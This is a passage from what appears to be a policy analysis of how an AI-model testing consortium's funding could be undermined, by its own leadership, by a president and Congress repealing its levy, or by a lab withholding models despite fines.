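No design in the tables would protect the consortium from leaders like these. If the consortium's board closed 83 percent of its tests, the levy would still arrive on time, the reserve would grow, and the endowment's trustees would have to find someone else to do the testing. A guaranteed income might hide the problem for a while, because the budget would look healthy.

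A president and Congress acting together could also defeat every funding option. If they repealed the levy, a two-year reserve would keep the consortium going for 27 months. They could not easily take money from a private trust, but they could end any legal duty on labs to hand over their models, which would leave the consortium with money but little to test.

A lab acting alone could do some of the same damage by paying its levy on time but withholding its next model. At the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $1 million a day, Google could withhold a model for 82 days before the fines equaled its levy.
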